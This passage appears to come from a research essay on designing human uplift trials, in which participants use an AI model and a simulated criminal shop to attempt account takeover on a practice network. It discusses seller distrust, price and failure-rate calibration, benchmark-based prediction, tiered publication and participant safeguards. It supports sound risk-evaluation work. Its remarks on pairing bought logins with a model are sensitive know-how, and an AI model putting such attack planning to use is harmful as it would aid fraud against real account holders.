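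Researchers can imitate some of the distrust by having sellers take the money and deliver nothing, or by closing the shop without warning, as INTERPOL's trainees did. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, studied cognitive bias in people attacking a practice network. A similar experiment could test whether participants keep paying a seller who has already cheated them. But no ethical trial can make volunteers fear prison, so they will probably buy more readily than real newcomers. If purchases mostly replace the model's help, results from the budget groups will understate the model's uplift for nervous attackers.

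Outdated prices matter only if correcting them changes what participants can afford. In the account-takeover exercise, participants could still buy all six logins if each cost five times as much. At ten times the price, they could afford only three, and their chance of getting at least one that works would fall from 55% to 33%. But if one login in four worked instead of one in eight, buying all six would raise that chance to 82%. Researchers who update the shop should therefore check the stock and failure rates as carefully as the prices.

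The AI model tested in the study may go out of date before the shop does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running another human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeds a set limit. That would save a lot of money, but predictions based on trials without purchases might not hold for attackers who buy inputs.

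Publishing the price list probably wouldn't help criminals much, since they can already see current prices and security companies publish averages. Detailed results could help them more, especially which purchases work best with a model and how successful participants used those purchases. Researchers can publish the success rates and approximate prices without naming any sellers, and show the rest only to vetted reviewers. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend this kind of tiered access for sensitive studies.

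To protect participants, researchers should tell them before they agree to take part that they will practise a crime on invented people. Researchers should also screen participants and keep the tools on the practice network. Mirian and colleagues had to pay real hackers to learn how well hired break-ins work. A simulated shop can reuse the findings from that kind of study, so researchers don't have to pay criminals again.
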